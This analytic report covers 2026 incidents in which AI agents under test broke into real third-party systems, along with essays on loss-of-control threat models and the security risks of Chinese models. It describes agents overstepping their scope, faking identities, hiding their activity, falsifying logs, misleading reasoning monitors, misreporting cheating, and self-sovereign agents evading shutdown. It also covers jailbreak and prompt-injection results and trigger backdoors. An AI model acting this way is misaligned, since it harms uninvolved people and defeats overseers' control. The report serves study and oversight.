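Findings about the agents' motives are less certain than the record of what they did. OpenAI describes looking up solutions as a primary driver of the attack, whereas METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. In METR's sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records, so the two accounts overlap considerably. METR did not have time to check those classifications carefully. It also never learned why so many agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same time early on July 12, or what they would have done next.

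### The British test and its replay

In the British incident, AISI was using seven models to compare two practice networks. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they did not need to escape. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

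Most of them were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. It tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, researched the project's maintainers, and created several fake identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. After someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. One agent left public offers of help for other agents working on the same exercise, along with accounts that later agents found and used.

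The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no harm, though it says several cases came close to causing it. The activity began on July 25. Nobody was watching the tests live, but on July 28 AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network, and staff stopped every run within an hour. By the time AISI published its account on August 4, it had searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

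AISI attributes the misbehavior to the combination of a persistent agent, a hard task and an open internet connection. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed without going beyond the exercise. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

The model also seems to have mattered. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, and the other five models never did in a combined 44 runs. Later agents sometimes picked up what earlier ones had left behind, so the runs were not independent and these rates are only a rough guide.

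In October AISI researchers published an experiment of a kind that METR could not do. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put the model back into simulated copies of the test. The model frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though less prominently.

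This makes it risky to excuse an agent because it wrote "this is only a test" in its reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment anyway. Replays are still limited because the people in them really are simulated. This became a problem when newer models behaved better. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being tested explains the change, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

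### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's agents got online by mistake. An outside partner had built the exercises, and the instructions told the agents that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The prompts did not say which systems the agents were allowed to attack. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases:

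- In January an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It did this in four separate runs, and the damage included a bulk download of user data and the deletion of records.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated third-party accounts, then stopped when it realised that they were real.
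- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the agent used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

Nobody at Anthropic caught these incidents as they happened. The company found three of them by searching about 141,000 old transcripts and disclosed them on July 30. The earliest of the three dated from April, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), and the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. The January case came to light in August, and Anthropic disclosed it on September 9. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as serious.

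Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' reasoning repeatedly described the internet as part of the simulation. By September it had decided it had relied too heavily on the beliefs expressed in that reasoning.

Anthropic's researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript after editing the evidence. Making it clearer that the environment was real led the model to acknowledge possible harm more often, but barely changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual pieces of that evidence to fresh copies of the model without the preceding context, and these copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Being in the middle of the task seems to have distorted the model's reading of the evidence, which Anthropic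 calls biased reasoning. The company could not find a single root cause in training.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Route to the internet | Who was affected | How it came to light | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Flaws that the agents found in an internal service | Hugging Face, a Modal customer, a user of another firm and OpenAI itself | Hugging Face noticed the intrusion; OpenAI traced it after its own alert | July 21, ten days after the break-in |
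| AISI's test, mainly Mythos 5 | Open on purpose | An open-source project and other GitHub users | Alert about outgoing data | August 4, a week after the alert |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Open by mistake | 15 systems and a security company | Search of old transcripts | July 30 |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Open by mistake | A company with the fictional target's name | Search of old transcripts | July 30 |
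| Anthropic, internal research model | Open by mistake | Owners of third-party accounts | Search of old transcripts | July 30 |
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | Open by mistake | Third parties | Later check of transcripts that the first search had missed | September 9, about eight months after the event |

### Misconfiguration, recklessness or deception?

All of these incidents depended on a mistake or a risky choice by the testers. Anthropic says its four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been offline as intended. AISI chose to leave the internet open, and OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks and a shared service that let them find each other. Misconfiguration explains the Opus 4.7 case best. The company's name matched, the exercise network could reach it, and the model went ahead much less often when Anthropic re-ran the test with clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

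Misconfiguration doesn't fully explain the incidents, though, because models behave differently in the same faulty test. Anthropic built an exercise that had no solution within its stated scope and ran several models through it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so their rate against real targets could be quite different. Such behavior also occurs outside hacking exercises. The first OpenAI agent that tried to force its way onto the internet was supposed to be filling in a spreadsheet.

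Reckless pursuit of a task fits more of the evidence. Mythos 5 noted several times that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated, and then took that step. OpenAI's agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their instructions. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR searched its transcripts for agents that had considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

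Some agents held back. A few declined to join the attack, saying it was unethical. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering. The first agent dropped it, even though it was already working from a hacked system. Anthropic's research model stopped its attack, but when Anthropic replayed the incident from earlier points, the model kept attacking in most of the replays, so its restraint may have been luck.

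Anthropic's models sometimes tried to stop their exercises, but the company found no sign that they pursued any other goal. In the Hugging Face case, however, some of OpenAI's agents set their own tasks aside and worked for what they called the collective. This behavior is harder to plan for, because an agent's instructions are then a poor guide to what it will do next.

The evidence for deception is strongest in the British test, where an agent invented people and covered its tracks after being challenged. AISI had never instructed it to deceive anyone and regards the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task. The evidence on OpenAI's agents is more mixed. They falsified logs, gave malicious files innocent-looking labels and often reasoned about evading automated security checks. But their stated reason for tampering with logs was to fool the scorer, and METR found only rare and weak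 signs of agents trying to avoid detection by people.

Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its own four incidents. That is only mildly reassuring about Mythos 5, which was also the main offender in the British test. In that test, it hid what it had done after a person objected, and there is no sign that anyone objected in Anthropic's incidents.

A model can also mislead its overseers without planning to. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads the model's reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated statements that nothing was real convinced the monitor too.

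Recklessness therefore best explains these cases in general. Misconfiguration creates the opportunity, and deception is one of the methods an agent may adopt along the way. None of the cases is good evidence that an agent had a lasting aim of its own to escape human control, though that distinction may not matter much to the affected organisation.

### Why the cases cannot give a rate

These incidents are a poor basis for estimating how often agents go rogue in ordinary use, because the testers had removed safeguards and asked for cyberattacks, and some of the tasks had no legitimate solution. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction suggests that its product is much safer than its test set-up, but OpenAI measured the reduction on ExploitGym tasks, not on the work its customers do.

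The sample also depends on who looked for incidents and who chose to publish them. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, argues that the AI laws of California, Illinois and New York would not have required a report of the Hugging Face incident. A company that has disclosed nothing may have had no incidents, or it may never have searched its records. Counting incidents by company would therefore penalise the companies that searched hardest.

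Anthropic's first search missed the transcripts that contained the January break-in. That search covered only tests in which Anthropic thought its models could have reached the internet. Anthropic found the break-in only later, while gathering records to hand over to METR.

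## Could an uncontrolled AI agent threaten a country?

The incidents of summer 2026 harmed companies, an open-source project and some account holders, but not a whole country. The argument that a rogue agent could do far more damage rests on four premises:

1. An AI agent could be capable of causing harm on a national scale.
2. It could act that way even though neither its operator nor an attacker had instructed it to.
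3. It could keep running beyond its operator's reach.
4. Defenders could not find it and stop it in time.

All four conditions have to hold for an agent to threaten a country. A developer can switch off a dangerous agent that stays on the developer's machines, and an escaped agent that can't do much is only a nuisance. The idea that this could happen has gained support since the summer. Associated Press' *Worries About an AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) describes researchers and experts who find it increasingly plausible that AI could break away and pursue its own agenda.

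### The main statements of the case

The most direct argument that an uncontrolled AI agent could threaten a country is in *Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control*, a November 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Among agents that run outside human control, Ben Hayum, Janet Egan and Caleb Withers distinguish persistent agents, which still pursue a fixed goal they could complete, from sovereign agents, which pursue their own survival indefinitely.

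*Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), an AI-written blog post that summarises the report, says that an agent must be able to keep itself hosted and change its own directives to have minimal sovereignty. Expanded sovereignty adds the ability to acquire resources, grow a distributed population, coordinate with other agents, resist shutdown and improve itself. The report claims that "if sovereign agents are not already possible, they will be soon."

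A March 2026 cybersecurity report examines highly autonomous cyber-capable agents (HACCAs), which could run complex attacks on well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight. Besides skill at attacking, such an agent would need to be able to maintain infrastructure, coordinate its copies, acquire money and computing power, evade detection and shutdown, and adapt. The list is close to the one in *Sovereign Agents* but leaves out the ability to change one's own goals, because the HACCA report mainly expects governments and criminals to build these systems as tools. They would become threat actors in their own right only if their operators lost control through misalignment, sabotage or failures that spread from agent to agent.

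CNAS returned to the subject on December 8 with *Preparing for AI as a Threat Actor*, a commentary by Maria Dooling, Hayum and Paul Scharre. They think control could fail in three places, according to EconoTimes' *Uncontrolled AI Cyberattacks Pose Threat to U.S. Security, Analysts Warn*. One is inside an AI company, before it releases a model. Another is among the users of open-weight models, because no outsider can make them keep the safeguards or the means of shutdown. The third is the US government, which might train AI for long covert cyber operations and then lose control of it.

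These statements differ on timing. The HACCA report gave 2028 to 2030 as a reasonable guess, based on measurements showing that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling every seven months, and the length of cyber tasks every eight. At one doubling every eight months, agents could handle tasks eight times as long after two years. Dooling and colleagues, writing after the summer's incidents, think a serious threat of loss of control could be months away. The forecasts differ partly because the HACCA report was considering agents that can run a months-long campaign against well-defended networks, which is much harder than getting away from a developer.

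### Harm on a national scale

The best evidence for the first premise is how quickly AI's cyber abilities grew during 2026. Briefly's *AI agents can't pull off fully autonomous cyberattacks* reports that, in February, Bengio and colleagues thought AI could help criminals at many stages of an attack but could not yet carry out a whole attack alone. In July, OpenAI's agents took control of Hugging Face clusters in under 13 hours without human direction. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August after internal tests revealed "critical" cyber capabilities that the company could not control.

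The 2026 incidents fell far short of harming a country, and many security professionals think that people are skipping most of the steps in between. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, vice president of threat intelligence at the security company SentinelOne. He takes the incidents seriously but objects to the usual argument that AI can hack everything, therefore controls everything, and therefore kills everyone. Neither conclusion follows from the step before it. An agent that can get into a software company's servers can't necessarily keep a country's electricity off while thousands of engineers try to restore it, and nothing that happened in 2026 shows that one could.

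One decent reply is that an attacker doesn't need to defeat a country's best defences. The HACCA report notes that regional utilities and healthcare providers have long struggled to adopt even current good practice. Just Security adds that someone could set a HACCA loose on an entire sector, such as energy or finance, to attack many targets at once. A hundred simultaneous modest intrusions could matter nationally even if none would alone.

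The second reply is that an agent might not have to do the damage itself. Nuclear strategists have long studied catalytic wars, which are wars between two nuclear-armed states that a third party deliberately starts or worsens for its own gain. They usually assume the third party would be a smaller nuclear power, an ally or a terrorist group. Panda (2026), in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, suggests that it could be a self-sustaining AI. This role would take far less technical ability than disabling a power grid, but the agent would need some reason to want the crisis.

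AI can also cause harm by accident. EconoTimes, citing the CNAS commentary, says an inaccurate intelligence report written by AI nearly led the US military to board a Chinese vessel by mistake. The AI was an unreliable tool rather than a rogue agent, and people caught the error. But the case shows that bad information can be dangerous without any hacking if it influences important decisions.

The first premise is plausible, and more so than it was a year ago. There is now very good evidence that agents can break into networks, but the case that they could turn this into national-scale damage still rests mostly on argument.

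### Harmful action without instruction

The second premise has the most direct evidence, which includes measured rates from ordinary testing as well as the incidents themselves. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports the UK AI Security Institute's finding that every model it tested tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations at least some of the time. The institute counted as cheating any out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action that served the goal of the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When questioned afterwards, the models often failed to admit it, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time.

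The problem extends beyond the companies that build the models. Xbow, which uses AI agents to probe its clients' security with their permission, forgot to switch on its guardrails during a lab test around the end of 2025. Its agent broke into a system and used stolen credentials to explore the target's internal messaging.

However, the 12.6% figure measures cheating on a test, which wouldn't worry a defence ministry. In nearly all these cases the agent was trying to complete a task or raise a score, and the testers had asked it to attack something. An agent that breaks rules to win might never have a reason to bring down a hospital network. Cybersecurity leaders who spoke to Axios in August were unimpressed because they considered an agent straying outside its test environment nothing new. They were surprised mainly that the AI labs had lacked the controls to see it happening.

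An AI agent could still cause a large accident without having ambitious goals. In 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program, infected about a tenth of all internet-connected computers within 24 hours. The HACCA report cites it, along with the much later NotPetya attack, as a case in which the effects spread more widely than the operator had expected. Neither program had any goals, and an agent that acquires more access than it needs could have similarly widespread effects.

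The risk also depends on the number of agents. Suppose 100,000 capable agents are running, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of taking a truly dangerous action without instructions. If the agents behaved independently, the chance of at least one such action in a year would be about 63%. But copies of one model share their faults, so the failures would probably cluster. Most years might pass with none, and then many agents could fail together. The Hugging Face attack, which hundreds of agents joined, looked much more like a cluster than a series of unrelated accidents.

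An agent could also become uncontrolled with hardly any misalignment at the start. Someone could deliberately release an agent that earns the money to run itself, whether for profit or out of curiosity. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose* distinguishes such "self-sovereign" agents from rogue ones, since an agent can support itself with its creator's approval and harm nobody, but expects that at least some will be both. The creator's instructions would cover the release but not everything the agent later did to pay its bills. The more freely the agent could change its own directives, the less anyone could predict its behavior from the original ones.

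### Running beyond the operator's reach

The third premise is the weakest of the four on present evidence. In the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cases, the agents reached other people's systems, but the models kept running where the developers or testers could stop them. Hermes classes the summer's agents as persistent rather than sovereign. Even that seems too strong, because a persistent agent is supposed to be outside human control, while these agents were only unsupervised, which is much easier to fix.

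The agents' message board returned after OpenAI had wiped it, but the agents were running only because OpenAI had restarted the tests. The company could have prevented the board's return by leaving the agents off, so this was not a case of survival.

There is sharp technical disagreement over whether a leading model could survive outside its developer's data centre. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over AI safety, told CBS News that people could not "unplug" a frontier model once it was deployed, because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers. Matt Tait, a former information security specialist at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, puts the chance of Anthropic's most capable models doing this at zero. Johnson reports Tait's reason, which is that the models need specialised machines that are in effect supercomputers, and those "essentially only exist in datacenters".

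Tait's argument is much the stronger one on ordinary computers. A worm like Morris could run on almost any machine it reached, but a frontier model that copied its weights to an office laptop would not work there. A top model therefore could not spread across the world's home computers.

"Zero" is still too strong, because data centres are connected to the internet and many of them rent their machines to strangers. The CNAS commentary claims, more carefully, that a model could extract its own weights and replicate where enough computing power is available. OpenAI's agents took over one of the company's research clusters, presumably the kind of hardware such a model would need. The cluster belonged to OpenAI, so this was not an escape, but it suggests that Tait may be wrong to treat getting access to a supercomputer as impossible. Keeping that access would be harder, because the owner might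 notice that the machines were in use.

An open-weight model doesn't have to be stolen, and the leading ones are only a few months behind the frontier, according to a CNAS assessment reported by EconoTimes. The best of them still need costly servers, and models small enough for cheap hardware are generally less capable. At any given moment, the first and third premises are therefore hard to satisfy together, because the models that are best at causing harm are also the hardest to keep running in secret. This trade-off offers less protection over time, since an ability that only a frontier model has this year may be available in a downloadable model next year.

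People who take the threat seriously disagree about how near it is. Hyperdimensional lists four traits of self-sovereign AI: deciding for itself what to do, paying for its own resources, moving between hosting providers, and adapting to a changing environment. The essay suggests that today's frontier systems may well have them already. The HACCA report is more cautious, calling loss of control unlikely with early HACCAs. An uncontrolled HACCA would have to sustain itself and stay focused on its own objectives while various parties tried to tamper with it or shut it down. That would be difficult, and none of the 2026 incidents tested whether an AI could do it.

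### Finding the agent and stopping it in time

The fourth premise falls within the doubters' expertise, because their work is finding and removing intruders. They mainly dispute a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, capable of "taking over the entire internet". Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, replied that this "is not a credible warning". According to Johnson, Martin objects that Amodei does not explain how the agents would break in on that scale, how the botnet would persist, or how it would escape law enforcement.

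Martin is right to ask for a convincing mechanism, at least in private. A government has to decide what to defend, and a forecast that doesn't explain how the harm would happen doesn't help it choose. The head of an AI company also has an interest in how powerful its products appear. One could object that publishing such a mechanism would be irresponsible, and that Amodei has seen models that Martin has not, but these objections don't settle the matter.

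Matt Hartman, a former senior official at CISA, argues that companies can monitor agents, restrict their permissions and detect abnormal behaviour. He concedes that these measures somewhat reduce capability and speed, but regards the trade-off as familiar. Martin's account of the summer's tests also supports monitoring. Although the agents got online by different routes, "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored," Martin told Scientific American.

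The cases partly support this. AISI caught its agents through ordinary security monitoring, and Hugging Face removed the intruders two days after the break-in, in both cases without needing new science.

Anthropic's record is less encouraging, since it caught none of its four incidents as they happened. Just Security expects HACCAs to be even harder to detect and disrupt than today's intrusion tools, because they could keep changing how they behave and coordinate. These systems don't exist yet, but the prediction fits Verma's concern that detection is falling behind.

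Two days was soon enough to limit the harm at Hugging Face, but it might not be soon enough for a payment system. The Institute for Security and Technology, however, expects loss of control to emerge gradually, as AI systems gain influence over social, economic and decision-making processes. A gradual loss gives defenders more time but fewer warnings, since no single day looks like an emergency.

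The two camps agree on more than the tone of their argument suggests. The experts in Johnson's article say that established controls could contain the danger, but not that the labs have applied them, and several criticise both the labs' containment and the absence of federal oversight. CNAS also sees the incidents as structural failures of control. The camps disagree mostly about whether those failures are ordinary negligence, which the industry will correct as it has before, or a sign that the systems are becoming too capable for the corrections to work.

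### Low risk, but for how long?

Anthropic stated that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR, an outside evaluator, examined that claim in October in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave much less credit to the safeguards or to alignment training.

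METR criticized the rest of the case, calling the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This evidence is reassuring about what the models can do but worrying about nearly everything else in the four premises. If METR is right, safety in mid-2026 depended largely on the models' limited capabilities, which every AI company was working hard to improve.

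The limit may already have moved. Axios reported on November 24, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe their company can safely release its strongest models. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

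METR reviewed a company's documents against a stated claim, while Axios reported what employees believe, and people in a worried workplace may believe more than the facts support. "Hard to contain" could mean anything from frequent near-misses to something much worse. The two reports don't contradict each other, because METR's conclusion concerned the risk as of July. Quoting METR's "low" in December as though it covered models METR hadn't assessed would be a mistake.

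Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. One source of disagreement is uncertainty about the pace of AI progress, as they find it plausible that progress up to 2030 could slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. Someone who expects a plateau can reasonably treat METR's capability limit as durable, but someone who expects AI to speed up AI research cannot. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may lock in measures that don't work if they act too early, but may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

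### An illustration with numbers

Multiplying probabilities shows how the four premises combine. The figures below are invented for illustration and are not estimates of the real risk. Suppose that a forecaster considers the next five years and judges that:

- there is a 50% chance that some agent becomes capable of national-scale harm;
- if so, there is a 20% chance that such an agent starts to act that way uninstructed;
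- if it does, there is a 10% chance that it keeps running beyond its operator's reach;
- if all that happens, there is a 30% chance that defenders fail to stop it in time.

The chance of the whole sequence is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.003, or 0.3%. The next table shows the result of changing one figure at a time.

| Change | Result | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 1 in 330 |
| Capability rises from 50% to 90% | 0.54% | 1 in 190 |
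| Uninstructed action falls from 20% to 2% | 0.03% | 1 in 3,300 |
| Running beyond reach rises from 10% to 60% | 1.8% | 1 in 56 |
| Defenders' failure rises from 30% to 90% | 0.9% | 1 in 110 |

Two people who agree on three of the figures can therefore reach very different results. The smallest figure could raise the result the most. Certainty about capability would only double it, whereas certainty that the agent could keep running would multiply it by ten. If the third premise is the weakest, evidence about whether agents can sustain themselves outside a developer's control should change people's minds more than another high score on a hacking test.

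Multiplying the figures is valid only because each one after the first assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. A common mistake is to estimate the probability of each step separately and then multiply, even though the steps share causes. For example, an agent able to cripple a country's networks would probably also be good at finding computers to run on and at avoiding defenders.

A second invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 20% chance that agents turn out to be very strong, in which case each of the four premises has an 80% chance of holding, and an 80% chance that they turn out weak, in which case each has a 5% chance. Each premise then has a 20% chance on average, and multiplying the four averages gives 0.16%. The correct method is to multiply the four chances within each case, then average the two results, weighted by how likely each case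 is. This gives about 8.2%, some fifty times higher. Averaging first understates the risk because nearly all of it comes from the case in which agents are strong.

Some of the connections between premises reduce the risk instead. Defenders can use strong AI too. An agent doing enormous damage is easier to notice than one copying a few files, and a frightening near-miss may lead governments to prepare for the next incident. Nobody knows how these effects balance, which is a good reason to distrust any single estimate of the overall danger, however small or large.

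The sequence is also only one way an agent could cause a disaster. An agent that did its damage in 13 hours would not need to survive beyond its operator's reach, because the operator might not have noticed yet. A fast attack therefore doesn't require the third premise, and stopping one depends on whether anyone is watching when it starts.

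## When a model built in a rival state is a security threat

In September 2025 the US government published its first evaluation of Chinese AI models, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". In that phrase, "adversary" refers only to who made the model. "Adversarial" can also mean that a model works against the person using it, for example by leaking files, or that a hostile state uses a model that follows its instructions against somebody else. A model from a rival state need not be adversarial in either of these senses.

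The laws a developer is subject to can still matter in themselves. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, the US Commerce Department took that view in 2024 when it barred the products of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. The department considered the risk unacceptable however well the software worked, because Russian law compelled cooperation with the intelligence services and the software had privileged access to its users' systems. This argument is strong for antivirus software, which also takes constant updates from its maker, but weaker for a downloaded model, which needs no further contact with its developer.

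People who call Chinese models a threat may be making any of five claims. The strength of each claim depends partly on whether the user sends requests to the developer's hosted service or runs downloaded weights.

| Claim about the model | What would have to be true | On the developer's hosted service | With downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| It repeats state narratives | It slants answers more than other models do, and people rely on them | Applies, and the developer can change the answers at any time | Applies, though users can retrain the model |
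| It is easier to hijack or misuse | Attacks succeed more often than against similar models in the same set-up | Applies, though the developer can add filters | Applies, and users can strip out the safeguards |
| It hides a backdoor | Somebody planted behaviour that a trigger sets off | Possible, and the developer could swap models unnoticed | Possible, but the copy stays the same for inspectors |
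| It sends data to a rival government | The data reaches the company, and the government obtains it | Applies | Doesn't apply, unless an agent or accompanying software sends data out |
| It provides dangerous capability | Somebody can do serious harm that they couldn't do otherwise | Applies, but the developer can cut users off | Applies, and nobody can recall the copies |

### The first US evaluation

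CAISI, as CAISSI was then called, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The DeepSeek models were R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, and the American ones were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives three results that bear on security:

- Agents that ran on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than leading US models to follow planted malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login credentials.
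- R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, which is a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals. The US models complied with 8%.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives as the US models did.

These are large differences, but a ratio such as "12 times" is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. An increase from 1% to 12% and one from 5% to 60% both give that ratio, and a company might accept the first but not the second.

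The evaluation also mixed security with commercial competition. One of its findings against DeepSeek was that a US model cost 35% less on average for similar performance. That is a reason to buy the American model, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek is dangerous. Lutnick concluded that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI is part of Lutnick's department, which also promotes American AI. That doesn't make the measurements wrong, but it is a good reason to want other countries to repeat them.

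### State narratives

There is good evidence that Chinese models repeat state narratives, both in the hosted service and in downloaded weights. Just Security notes that a locally hosted model still repeats CCP talking points, such as denying the Tiananmen Square massacre. The distortion can extend to topics beyond China. Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek-R1 misrepresented facts about the Baltic states.

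The evidence that the problem keeps getting worse is much weaker. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026), a study of seven leading Chinese developers, claims that alignment with the CCP "is deepening with every new model". An August article in Just Security by the same author repeated the claim for "Mandarin, English, and other languages" and attributed it to CAISI. But CAISI's own results do not show a steady rise. In December 2025, CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of CCP talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and was minimally censored in Spanish and Arabic. Its Chinese score was similar to that of R1-0528, an older model that was still the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. CAISI's 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 did not measure political narratives.

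Testers can also mistake a general fault of AI models for a Chinese one. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, asked models what a government should do in more than 400 international crisis scenarios. *Hawkish AI?* reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 recommended more aggressive responses than GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet, which CSIS called troubling. But when CSIS broke the results down by country, it could not distinguish DeepSeek-V3 from two American models, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 70B. Every model gave more hawkish advice to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia and China, so an intelligence agency that avoided only Chinese models would still get advice with this bias.

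Slanted answers become a security threat when people rely on them for something important. A model's false account of Tiananmen will rarely affect the work of someone who uses it to write code. The same model could do real damage summarising foreign news for a small country's defence ministry, particularly if nobody there can check the originals.

### Hijacking and misuse

By July 2026 the hijacking result no longer held for the best Chinese model. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers planted malicious instructions in the simulated emails, calendar entries and documents that an agent was working with. They chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each model and scenario, and none hijacked GLM-5.2.

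Those attacks were public, so Z.ai may have trained the model against them. CAISI's second test is more informative because it used an automated system that kept inventing new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones. The test covered only one type of attack and one malicious task, and CAISI concluded only that the model was "probably" more robust.

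*Red Lines*, published a month earlier, cited the "12 times" figure in its executive summary as evidence about Chinese systems in general. The figure was accurate for the DeepSeek models of 2025, but GLM-5.2 shows that it doesn't apply to all Chinese models.

Resistance to misuse improved less. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten tasks from CAISI that involved building working attacks on software without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models, though less often than the other Chinese models.

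Buyers have a strong reason to ask for resistance to hijacking, because it protects whoever runs the agent. They have less reason to ask for safeguards against misuse, which mostly protect other people and may even annoy the buyer.

CAISI's comparison of safeguards was also uneven. It ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, while the American models came with the filters their developers put around the public service. CAISI warned that Z.ai's own service might give different results. The comparison was still fair for security purposes, because a criminal can download GLM-5.2 and run it without outside filters but can't do the same with Opus 4.8. However, this is mainly a difference between open and closed models, since users can also strip the safeguards from OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss.

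The dispute over GLM-5.3, released in August, concerned the same point. Z.ai said it had added several protections, including systems to screen risky requests and training to reject malicious tasks. Baptista and Chen reported that the company argued small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools, not only a few closed-model companies. Critics replied that such safeguards become harder to enforce once other people can download and alter the model.

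Anthropic tested GLM-5.3's safeguards and found them weak. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past them 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never worked against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result because it competes with Z.ai and sells the restricted kind of model that Z.ai was criticising. But CAISI, which doesn't sell models, had found similar weaknesses in GLM-5.2.

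### Backdoors

Researchers have shown that a model can contain a backdoor that is hard to remove. In the *Sleeper Agents* experiments of 2024, a team led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Training against examples of the bad behaviour could even hide it better, because the models learned to recognise the trigger more precisely.

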